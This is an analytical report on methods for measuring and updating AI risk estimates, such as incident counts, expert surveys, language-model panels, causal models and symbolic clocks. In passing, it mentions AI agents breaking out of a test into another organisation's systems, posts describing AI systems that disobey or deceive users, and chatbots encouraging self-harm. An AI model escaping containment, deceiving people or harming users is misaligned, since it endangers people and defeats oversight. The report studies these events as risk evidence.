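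The change could have moved the count either way. The old definition was looser and let in more cases, but the newer models probably find cases that the old one missed. The OECD is applying the new method to older entries, and until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 combines two measures. If an assessor needs a long series sooner, the usual solution is to run both methods on the same month. If the old method found 200 incidents and the new one found 300, the assessor could multiply the older figures by 1.5, though the factor may differ between types of harm.

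### Breaking a count into its parts

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count mixes the amount of AI use, the harm per use, and the likelihood that people notice and report the harm. It helps to split the last of these in two, because a victim may tell a local journalist whose article never reaches a database:

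*incidents in the database = use × harm per use × chance of being reported × chance of being recorded*

In the invented example below, use doubles and the chance of being reported rises by half.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 10 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of being reported | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of being recorded | 50% | 50% |
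| Incidents in the database | 10 | 30 |

The count triples and actual harm doubles, although AI is exactly as safe to use as before.

The same tripling could reflect a different change in harm per use. If the chance of being reported had stayed at 20%, harm per use would have risen by half. If it had doubled to 40%, harm per use would have fallen by a quarter. A steady count can also hide an increase in harm. If use and harm per use both double while journalists lose interest and the chance of being reported falls to a quarter of what it was, the count stays the same although there is four times as much harm.

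Comparisons between products have the same problem. ChatGPT was named in 35 of the 2025 incidents that Cybernews examined, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. ChatGPT's higher count could simply reflect more users, and most entries named no product.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately and then comparing their growth. The assessor first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The answer falls into one of four groups. A problem is "escalating" if use and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is not. If use is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it doesn't. When the plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, they recommend giving no answer.

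In the invented example, safeguards did not improve and the number of victims doubled. The example would still count as "mitigating", which Mengesha and colleagues take as a sign that safeguards are working. A panel that uses these labels should publish its estimate of total harm next to them.

Their own case study shows how much the result depends on whether one counts database entries or conversations. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated the number of conversations behind those entries, which rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nine of the 12 entries for 2025 were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase comes from the other three, one of which rests on an OpenAI statement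 that gave user numbers. A company can therefore add thousands of conversations to the estimate by publishing a statistic, even if its product has not changed.

### What goes unreported

Both large databases depend heavily on the news, and newsworthy harms aren't a random sample of all harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly argues that few journalists write about deceptive AI behaviour because it is technical and rarely causes deaths.

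Incident counts, like news scans, tend to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as a likely example. Every account came from an adult, such as a journalist or a lawyer, rather than from the child. Counts also sometimes overstate harm, since one product can generate many entries.

This selection affects which dangers seem to be growing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. A deepfake leaves a file that anyone can share, while someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never find out. The hypothetical panel can therefore learn something about fraud from a rising total, but very little about loss of control.

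Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper compares AI use with an index of incidents drawn from the database, company disclosures and official notices, and finds that incidents have declined relative to use. But it suggests that the second effect is much stronger in the database, and that under-reporting is therefore growing. If so, at least part of the decline comes from incidents going unreported, not from AI becoming safer.

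*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far unreported incidents could distort a comparison. Suppose a database has 100 incidents one year and 150 the next, and that between 50% and 90% of incidents go unreported each year. The true number is then between 200 and 1,000 in the first year and between 300 and 1,500 in the second, so it could have fallen by 70% or risen to 7.5 times its earlier level. If the unreported share was the same in both years, the true number rose by half. The panel can therefore use a trend without knowing how much goes unreported, as long as it has reason to believe that the share has stayed steady.

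Surveys can provide a check on incident counts that does not depend on journalists. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of companies reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those companies, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests incidents became more frequent at companies that already had them, without spreading to more companies. But companies may just have noticed more of their incidents, and the survey excluded China.

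### Estimating a rate from a few events

National totals run to hundreds or thousands, but a panel may have only a handful of the events it cares about, such as break-ins by AI agents. Suppose its members start with an estimate of one incident every two years, held about as confidently as if they had watched for two years and seen one. Three incidents then happen within six months. Taken alone, those months suggest a rate of six a year, but three events are too few to justify discarding the earlier estimate entirely.

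The gamma–Poisson rule combines the two. The panel adds the real incidents to the imagined one, adds the real time to the imagined time, and divides:

*(1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 1.6 incidents a year*

The Poisson distribution describes the number of events that occur at random at a steady rate, and the gamma distribution describes uncertainty about that rate. The estimated rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 3.5 incidents a year. If no incidents had occurred in the six months, the estimate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

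The result also depends on how firmly the members held their first belief. Someone who was as sure as if they had seen five incidents in ten years starts from the same rate of 0.5 a year, but ends at 8 ÷ 10.5, or 0.76. Someone whose belief was only as firm as if they had seen half an incident in one year also starts from 0.5, but ends at 3.5 ÷ 1.5, or 2.3. The panel should therefore agree on both the imagined incidents and the imagined time before it looks at the news.

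The rule can also account for growing use. If agents did twice as much work in those six months as before, the period counts as a full year at the old level of use. The rate is then 4 ÷ 3, or 1.3 incidents per year at the old level. At the new level, the panel should expect 2.7 incidents a year. Adjusting for use therefore lowers the estimated risk per task but raises the expected number of incidents.

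### When disclosures come in a burst

The gamma–Poisson rule assumes that incidents happen independently, at a steady rate, and that the panel hears about each one promptly. These assumptions fail when one disclosure prompts others. Suppose that after one company admits a break-in, two others search their records for the past two years and each finds an older case. All three disclosures arrive within six months, but the searches cover two years of activity. The estimate should therefore be (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 2), or 1.0 a year, not the 1.6 that results from counting only six months. If all three break-ins came from the same faulty piece of software, the panel might count them as one, which gives 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5 a year, the same as before the disclosures.

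For example, editors added 15 Kosovo entries in three months, a rate of 60 a year. But the events themselves took place between late August 2025 and the end of May 2026, a rate of about 20 a year. Even that rate wasn't steady, because nine of the events fell between 30 April and 30 May, shortly before an election on 7 June.

If independent events arrive at a steady rate, monthly counts usually stay within about one or two square roots of their average. The OECD's average is 326 incidents a month, and the square root of that is about 18. The count for January 2026 was 435, which is 109 above the average, or about six square roots. Growth explains some of the difference, but such a large gap suggests that the incidents, the news coverage or both come in clusters.

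Sudden rises in incident counts are hardest to interpret when attention and danger rise together. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British AI Security Institute helped to fund, collects posts on X in which people describe AI systems disobeying or deceiving them. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that the observatory found over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 so far that year. Most cases came from programmers who use AI at work, and most did no serious harm.

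The increase in posts in July may mean that agents are becoming less obedient. It may also mean that more people used agents, or that the attack on Hugging Face that month led users to notice and post about behaviour they would previously have ignored. If publicity caused the increase, many of the July posts should describe older events, and the number of posts should fall once the news fades. If the agents changed, the increase should persist and be concentrated in particular models. The panel could check both explanations using the posts.

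### What better data would need

The figure that assessors most often lack for this calculation is the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues write that outsiders rarely know how many people use a particular system or how many decisions are automated. They suggest combining partial sources. For example, an analyst could estimate exposure to voice-cloning fraud by multiplying the census population of each age group by the share of that group who say in surveys that scammers have called them. Developers could make much better estimates possible by publishing totals from their own logs for each type of use.

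Protected reporting would bring in incidents that people now keep quiet. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. They can also report near misses, so engineers can learn about a problem before anyone dies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes this system as mature and its equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation as less standardised. The ai-incidents.eu register has a form for confidential reports, but protecting an employee whose contract forbids disclosure would take a law.

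Several governments have made some reports compulsory:

| Scheme | Who must report | What they must report | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Law in place, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
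| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Takes effect in January 2027 |

According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI as of May 2026. These laws do not guarantee public data, because the EU's reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and neither state requires public disclosure.

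If officials did publish the state reports, even a count of zero would be useful, because the laws apply to so few companies. A panel whose prior belief was equivalent to having seen one serious incident in two years would lower its estimate from 0.5 to 0.33 incidents a year after a full year without a report, provided it trusted the companies to comply. But when a new law takes effect, the number of reports will probably rise because companies have to report, so the panel should start a new series on that date.

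In October 2026 about 400 scientists proposed a registry for AI incidents, which is still only a proposal. A registry would mainly make reported incidents more likely to be recorded. If reporting were voluntary, the harms that nobody reports now would mostly stay missing. The registry would help most if every entry gave the dates of both the event and the report, linked to other entries about the same event, and included an estimate of how much people used the system.

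## Combining the evidence into one overall judgement

Single events, capability trends and incident counts are each evidence about only part of the risk, so assessors have to combine them into one published judgement. They can do this by repeatedly surveying experts, building a causal risk model, setting a symbolic clock or writing a report. These methods differ in how they turn evidence into a conclusion and in how easily a reader can trace a change in the judgement to the event that caused it.

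### Repeated expert surveys

In a survey, each expert weighs whatever evidence they have read or seen, and the organisers combine the answers without anyone listing that evidence. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a large Delphi study of this kind in late 2025.

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

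For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of everyone's answers with anonymous reasons, and could change their own. The organisers then averaged the answers without requiring agreement. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

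The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
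| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order of these five means little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points and most of the intervals overlap. The high estimates across the full set of risks are more striking. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by September 2030. Even with precautions, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

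Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these figures up, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI-designed biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Without assuming independence, the survey's figures are compatible with any overall probability from 21.5%, if every other catastrophe happens only with the most probable one, to 100%.

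The individual figures may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Many may have joined because they were worried, and they rated the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that margin would allow an estimate of 20% where the platforms give 2%. The difference matters for policy because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

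The word "catastrophic" also covers very different harms. An expert may have been thinking of $100 billion in losses from cybercrime, while a reader who sees the 21% imagines a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some harms already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion counts as neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

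Results also depend on the question. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth when the organisers asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by average severity.

### What a repeat would show

The 272 specialists in 24 subjects gave their last answers in November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise to track how opinions change as AI improves, which could also show whether this year's alarm has spread. Mother Jones reports that the people most worried about an AI takeover used to expect the danger in about a decade and now expect it within a few years, and that some sceptics have partly changed their minds. But it also describes the people warning of such risks as a small community, so their change of mind is weak evidence of what the specialists now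 think.

A repeat can measure a change of opinion only if the organisers keep other things the same. Even then, chance differences between panels can move the figures. Judging by the published interval for dangerous capabilities, two separate panels of this size could differ by up to about seven points without any real change of opinion. If a new panel said 27% next year, nobody could be sure that the experts had become more worried. Asking the same people again would reduce this noise, although 58 of the 272 dropped out within three months.

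The end date matters as well. An expert who gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance over five years, with the risk spread evenly, should give about 17.6% a year later for the same deadline of September 2030, simply because less time is left. If the organisers asked about "the next five years" again, the same expert should still say 21.5%.

In the later rounds, the organisers filled in people's earlier answers to save them work. That is sensible within one study, but if the study were repeated, it would encourage people to leave their old answers unchanged. The organisers could show last year's answers to half of the panel and compare the two halves. They could also ask each person which event had changed their mind most, because they could not tell from a new average what had caused it.

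### Language models as a fast panel

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models in place of the experts. They gave a model five roles, such as malware analyst and threat-intelligence analyst, and asked each role for an estimate, a range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator then summarised the answers anonymously, and the five roles revised their estimates.

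Nobody knows the true probability that, for example, a ransomware attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the models, playing five roles in a single round, to predict it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other agents' scores as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

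These predictions relied heavily on what the models had learned about the agents in training. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the predictions were little better than noise. The method may therefore work worse for events unlike anything in the training data, which are the events assessors most need help with. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

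The models' estimates agreed fairly well with people's. In one earlier study, two panels of human experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with AI help. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1's were within 5 points of one panel's. In a study of ransomware, the models' probabilities were close to people's, but their estimates diverged from people's on open-ended numbers, such as how many criminals would try.

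One disagreement exposed a badly worded question in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that a paying victim hands over $550,000. The question was about the amount a paying victim hands over, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and got $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They clarified the question and ran it again, which few organisers could do with a panel of human experts, and GPT-5.1 then came within 6% of the human median.

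In the most relevant test for updating a risk assessment, Lorenz and Fritz reproduced a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will contribute to sea-level rise, then gave observations from after 2018 to GPT-5.1. Its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A national AI panel could similarly ask a model the same questions before and after giving it a report of one event. The change in its answers would be the model's estimate of how much that event matters. The sea-level test shows that the estimates respond to new evidence, but not that they move by the right amount.

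The choice of model can affect an estimate more than the role the model is asked to play. In the first round of the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five roles played by one model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Switching to a newer model between reviews could also move the estimate by several points without any new evidence. To detect this, the assessor can run last year's questions and evidence through the new model. Using models from several companies would also help, because a model may have learned its developer's views about how dangerous AI is.

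### Causal risk models

A causal risk model breaks a pathway into steps and gives each step a probability. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a model needs scenarios to avoid omitting risks, and numbers to help people choose between precautions.

The simplest version is an event tree, which starts with one event and branches at each step according to what happens next. Suppose the invented panel gives the three steps to a severe AI-enabled cyberattack these probabilities over five years:

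- a capable group attempts one: 50%;
- its AI agents get into a critical system: 40%;
- the damage passes the panel's threshold: 50%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives 10%, the panel's published figure. Suppose the members had expected no model to solve the British cybersecurity test Zero Energy for another two years, and had agreed to raise the probability of the second step from 40% to 60% if one solved it sooner. When OpenAI's model did, the estimate would have become 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%, and readers could have seen which step had changed and why.

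*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a systematic way to prepare such rules. The researchers assign a measurable indicator of AI capability to each step, then ask experts to estimate the step's probability at several levels of that indicator, with a best guess and a confidence interval. They use a simulated panel of language models as well as human experts. When a new model comes out, its test results determine the new probabilities without another survey. The method's weak point is the experts' guess about what a test score means for real attacks, which may be wrong from the start or become outdated.

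### Adding up the pathways

Once the panel has a figure for each pathway, it can calculate the chance that at least one of the harms occurs. If the pathways are independent, the formula is:

*chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)*

The next table shows what happens when a break-in by AI agents raises the loss-of-control figure from 2% to 5.8%, as in the earlier example.

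| | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe AI-enabled cyberattack | 10% | 10% |
| Serious loss of control | 2% | 5.8% |
| AI-enabled biological attack | 1% | 1% |
| At least one, if independent | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| At least one, lowest possible | 10% | 10% |
| At least one, highest possible | 13% | 16.8% |

The last two rows are the bounds on the total if the pathways aren't independent. The total is highest if no two harms happen together, because then the three probabilities add up. It is lowest if the two less likely harms happen only alongside a severe cyberattack, because then they add nothing to its 10%. In that case, the break-in almost triples the risk of losing control without changing the total, so a panel that published only the total would hide the increase.

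These bounds assume that the break-in is evidence about only one pathway. But if AI companies cannot contain their strongest agents, cyberattacks also become more likely. A Bayesian network can represent this link in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. When assessors learn that one event has happened, they use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the events connected to it.

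Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that companies cannot reliably contain their agents, and fills in the network like this:

| | If companies cannot contain their agents | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in like the one observed | 60% | 11% |
| Severe AI-enabled cyberattack | 18% | 8% |
| Serious loss of control | 10% | 0% |
| AI-enabled biological attack | 1% | 1% |

These numbers reproduce the panel's original 10%, 2% and 1%. The break-in raises the probability that companies cannot contain their agents from 20% to 58%. The loss-of-control estimate rises to 5.8%, as before, but the cyberattack estimate now rises too, from 10% to 13.8%. The chance of at least one harm rises from 12.5% to 19.3%. This exceeds the highest total in the earlier table because two pathways have changed.

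About three percentage points of that increase depend on the assumption that poor containment makes severe cyberattacks more likely. If the panel put the probability of such attacks at 10% in both columns, the total would rise only to 16.0%. Members who disagree can therefore argue about a particular number instead of the overall result.

Touzet and colleagues find that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies, and that published scenarios usually cover a single area and only part of the route from AI to harm. They also suggest copulas, which are formulas that join separate probability distributions and specify how strongly the variables depend on each other. A copula is useful when assessors believe two harms are related but cannot say why.

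A causal model is unreliable when its structure is wrong, and it cannot include a pathway that nobody has thought of. This problem is worse for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains that engineers can divide a power grid into generators and cables with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model in this way. An AI system can also fail in new ways that the causal model does not include.

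For this reason, the paper recommends broad bands, such as factors of ten, rather than exact probabilities. Its workbook combines the bands into a report card. Broad bands avoid false precision, but a band from 1% to 10% would hide the increase from 2% to 5.8%. A panel could therefore keep its exact working figures in an appendix.

### Symbolic clocks

The best-known symbolic clock is the Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on which midnight stands for the destruction of civilisation. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. According to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the Bulletin introduced the clock two years later at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board reviews the state of the world every year and decides whether to move the hands. In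 January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest so far.

Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that the Doomsday Clock's setting reflects four areas: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies, which include AI. She attributed the nuclear danger partly to conflicts involving nuclear-armed states and slow progress in arms control. The board combines the four areas by judgement, and a second on the clock does not correspond to any probability, so readers cannot work out how much of the four-second move came from AI.

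An annual decision also misses fast events. According to Angus's *85 Seconds to Disaster*, the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, the same setting it had started at in 1947. At the end of November 2026 it still stood at 85 seconds, after a year in which AI agents had attacked another company.

Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who works with the Bulletin, considers AI an extremely urgent threat, though some people object that comparing it to the atomic bomb exaggerates the danger. When an interviewer asked him about estimates of a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, he was glad that the world can finally discuss such risks and called open discussion the first step towards safety. If the clock's purpose is to encourage that discussion, it does well, because its setting often makes news around the world. It is much less useful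 to an official who has to divide a budget between nuclear and AI risks.

IMD's AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock, covers only "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI systems that act without human oversight and could do great harm. IMD (2024) first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later, IMD moved it from 24 minutes to 20, the largest single move until then (IMD (2025)). IMD moved it to 18 in March 2026 and had announced no later change by early December.

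IMD considers three qualities of AI systems. Sophistication is how well they reason, autonomy is how far they act without people, and execution is how much they can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons. It also considers laws and company policies, which could move the clock's hands back. Its software follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their opinions. IMD doesn't explain on its methodology page how much weight each part gets, so an outsider could not predict how far the clock would move if AI systems became more autonomous in a year when robots made no progress.

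IMD listed dozens of developments behind its March move, including four major models in 25 days, AI agents in ordinary office software and a Pentagon strategy for an "AI-first" military. It also listed the first enforcement of the EU's AI law, which presumably counted in the other direction. IMD combined all of these into a single two-minute move, so readers can't tell which ones made the difference.

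IMD also named developments that could move the clock next, such as agents that work continuously across organisations and advanced models that coordinate with other AI systems. These are useful indicators, although IMD didn't define them precisely or say how many minutes each would move the clock.

In response to worries about public alarm, IMD says on its website that the clock is meant to raise awareness and make a complex subject easier to understand. It says its numbers are not predictions but are meant to show trends and prompt discussion, and it compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not exist. That is a fair defence of a communication tool. But IMD also calls its approach "more rigorous" than the probabilities that well-known researchers give. This claim is harder to defend, because a probability with a deadline can turn out to be badly wrong, while no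 event could show that the clock should have read 15 minutes instead of 18.

### Written synthesis with confidence language

Most official assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, are still narratives. They describe in prose what the research, test results and accounts of incidents mean. Narratives are better than the other methods at including evidence that doesn't fit a model.

Some authors define their probability words to keep them from being too vague. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent that evidence is.

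A stated confidence level also shows readers how far the next event could move an estimate. In the earlier example of incident rates, the same three incidents raised an estimate of 0.5 a year to 0.76 when it was firmly held and to 1.6 when it was held less firmly.

With defined words, as with bands, whether readers notice a change can depend more on where the boundaries are than on what happened. On the IPCC's scale, 2% and 5.8% are both "very unlikely", so the break-in would not change the wording. In the British risk register, the same increase would move the risk from the 1–5% band to the 5–25% band, which looks dramatic.

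The process also hides how much each piece of evidence counted. If reviewers ask for a softer sentence and the authors agree, readers can't tell from the final text whether new evidence or a compromise caused the change. Authors can prevent this by printing a number beside each defined word and keeping a list of changes and the reasons for them.

### How the four methods compare

The table compares the four methods, with language-model panels listed separately because they work much faster than human ones.

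| Method | What a reader can check | Speed | Can a reader see which event caused a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Questions, answers and reasons, but not the evidence each person relied on | Months | Only if the organisers ask |
| Language-model panel | Instructions, evidence and reasons for every estimate | Fast enough to repeat after each event | Yes, by running it with and without the event |
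| Causal risk model | Every step and number, if the assessors publish them | Slow to build, quick to update | Yes, because the event changes particular numbers |
| Symbolic clock | Topics and examples, but not their weights | Once or twice a year at most so far | No |
| Written synthesis | Sources and arguments, but not how the authors weighed them | Months for a full report | Only if the authors keep a list of changes |

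Causal models are the most traceable method, and the main advantage of writing their numbers down is that other people can find the mistakes. But the numbers mostly come from expert judgement, so causal models can't replace surveys. A model with 30 invented probabilities can also look more scientific than a plain statement of how little anyone knows.

A national panel could therefore use a causal model to hold its current estimates, survey experts once a year on the steps for which there are no data, and use language models between surveys to find out which assumptions matter most. The published report would explain the results in words and list every change. After the invented break-in, one entry in that list could read:

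*Serious loss of control within five years: 5.8%, previously 2%. Reason: AI agents broke out of a test and into another organisation's computers, which we judge three times as likely if a serious loss of control is coming. Confidence: low, because nobody knows how often companies' monitoring fails.*

Someone who thinks careless laboratories make such break-ins common, and that the ratio should be 1.5, would get 3.0% for loss of control and, if the pathways are independent, 13.5% for at least one of the three harms.

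## Checking whether past updates were sound

After publishing changes for a few years, the panel can check whether it changes its mind too much, too little or too often in one direction. It can't compare its loss-of-control estimate with the outcome, because loss of control will hopefully never happen. Two tests avoid this problem by using only the panel's past estimates.

### No foreseeable direction

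The first test is that today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates the panel might hold later, weighted by how probable each one is. If the panel publishes 10% today and its members are sure that they will publish 15% next year, they already have a reason to believe 15% and should publish it now. The break-in example met this condition. The panel saw a 21% chance of moving to 5.8% and a 79% chance of moving to 1.0%, and the weighted average of these matched its estimate of 2%.

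Sound estimates don't have to rise as often as they fall. Suppose the panel gives a severe AI-enabled cyberattack a 10% chance by the end of 2031, with the same risk in each of the five years. If no attack comes, the estimate should fall to 8.1% after the first year, then to 6.1%, 4.1%, 2.1% and finally zero. A sound panel has a 90% chance of producing this record, so five falls in a row don't by themselves show bias. In the other 10% of cases the estimate jumps to 100%, which balances the small falls.

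The test works only with a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2031. If the panel always asks about "the next five years" and expects AI to become more dangerous, its risk estimate will rise at each review even if the panel has made no mistake.

### Two clocks

The IMD clock is an obvious candidate for the test, because IMD has reported four moves and all of them were forward.

| Date | Minutes to midnight |
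|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 |
| December 2024 | 26 |
| February 2025 | 24 |
| September 2025 | 20 |
| March 2026 | 18 |

In September 2025 IMD also wrote that without stronger safeguards and collective action the hands were "likely to continue to move forward", and six months later it moved them forward again. If the minutes stood for a probability and IMD doubted that the safeguards would come, it should have moved the hands further in September.

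But four moves are weak evidence of bias. If forward and backward moves were equally likely, all four would be forward about 6% of the time. If each move had an 80% chance of being two minutes forward and a 20% chance of being eight minutes back, the clock's expected movement would be zero, and all four would be forward 41% of the time.

IMD may also have been surprised each time. One of its professors, Amit Joshi, explained the first move by saying that AI was "moving faster than expected". That is a reasonable explanation for the first move and perhaps the second, but an assessor who is surprised four times in the same direction should start to expect faster progress.

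The best defense of the clock is IMD's own statement that it isn't a forecast. A measure of present conditions can be accurate even when people can predict which way it will move, as with a growing child's height. But if the clock works this way, an official who already expected AI to advance should not raise a risk estimate just because the hands moved. Only the unexpected part of the move is new evidence. IMD could show how large that part is by stating, with each setting, where it expects the hands to be a year later.

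The Doomsday Clock has moved toward midnight 18 times and away from it eight times, according to a Wikipedia count cited in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’* (Mawson, 2026). *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (The Telegraph India, 2026) reports that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock back when the superpowers cooperated in the 1960s, and again in 1991 after they signed a major arms treaty. The 1991 change put it at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has been. It has moved back only once since then, in 2010. In some years the Bulletin leaves it unchanged, as in 2024, when it stayed at 90 seconds (Rogers, 2026, *Doomsday Clock 2026*).

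This record is evidence that the Bulletin's board responds to good news as well as bad. It still leans forward, since if each of the 26 moves had been equally likely to go either way, there would be only about a 4% chance of eight or fewer backward moves. Some critics worry that people will stop believing the repeated warnings. The same excuses apply as for IMD, whose clock has had only two years to move back. A backward move after a strong new law would be the best available sign that IMD also weighs both good and bad news.

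### Movement and uncertainty

The second test catches an assessor who keeps changing their mind without learning anything. It comes from the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define two quantities for a series of probability estimates:

*movement = the sum of the squared changes in the estimate*

*uncertainty = p × (1 − p)*

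Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and is zero when the assessor is sure. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if an assessor updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Suppose the panel's estimate for a severe cyberattack goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10%, up to 20% and back to 10% again.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
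|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0 |

Total movement is 0.04, and the panel is as uncertain as when it started. The panel may have overreacted to two alarming stories and then corrected itself.

An assessment whose movement differs from its reduction in uncertainty may still be sound, because the two are equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.19. If the first coin lands on heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 0.31. If the first coin lands on tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.06. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is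 0.19, the same as the initial uncertainty.

The panel's zigzag could be similar bad luck. Suppose that whenever the panel was at 10%, the next piece of evidence was equally likely to move it to 20% or to zero, and whenever it was at 20%, to 10% or 30%. A perfectly sound panel would then follow the zigzag one time in 16.

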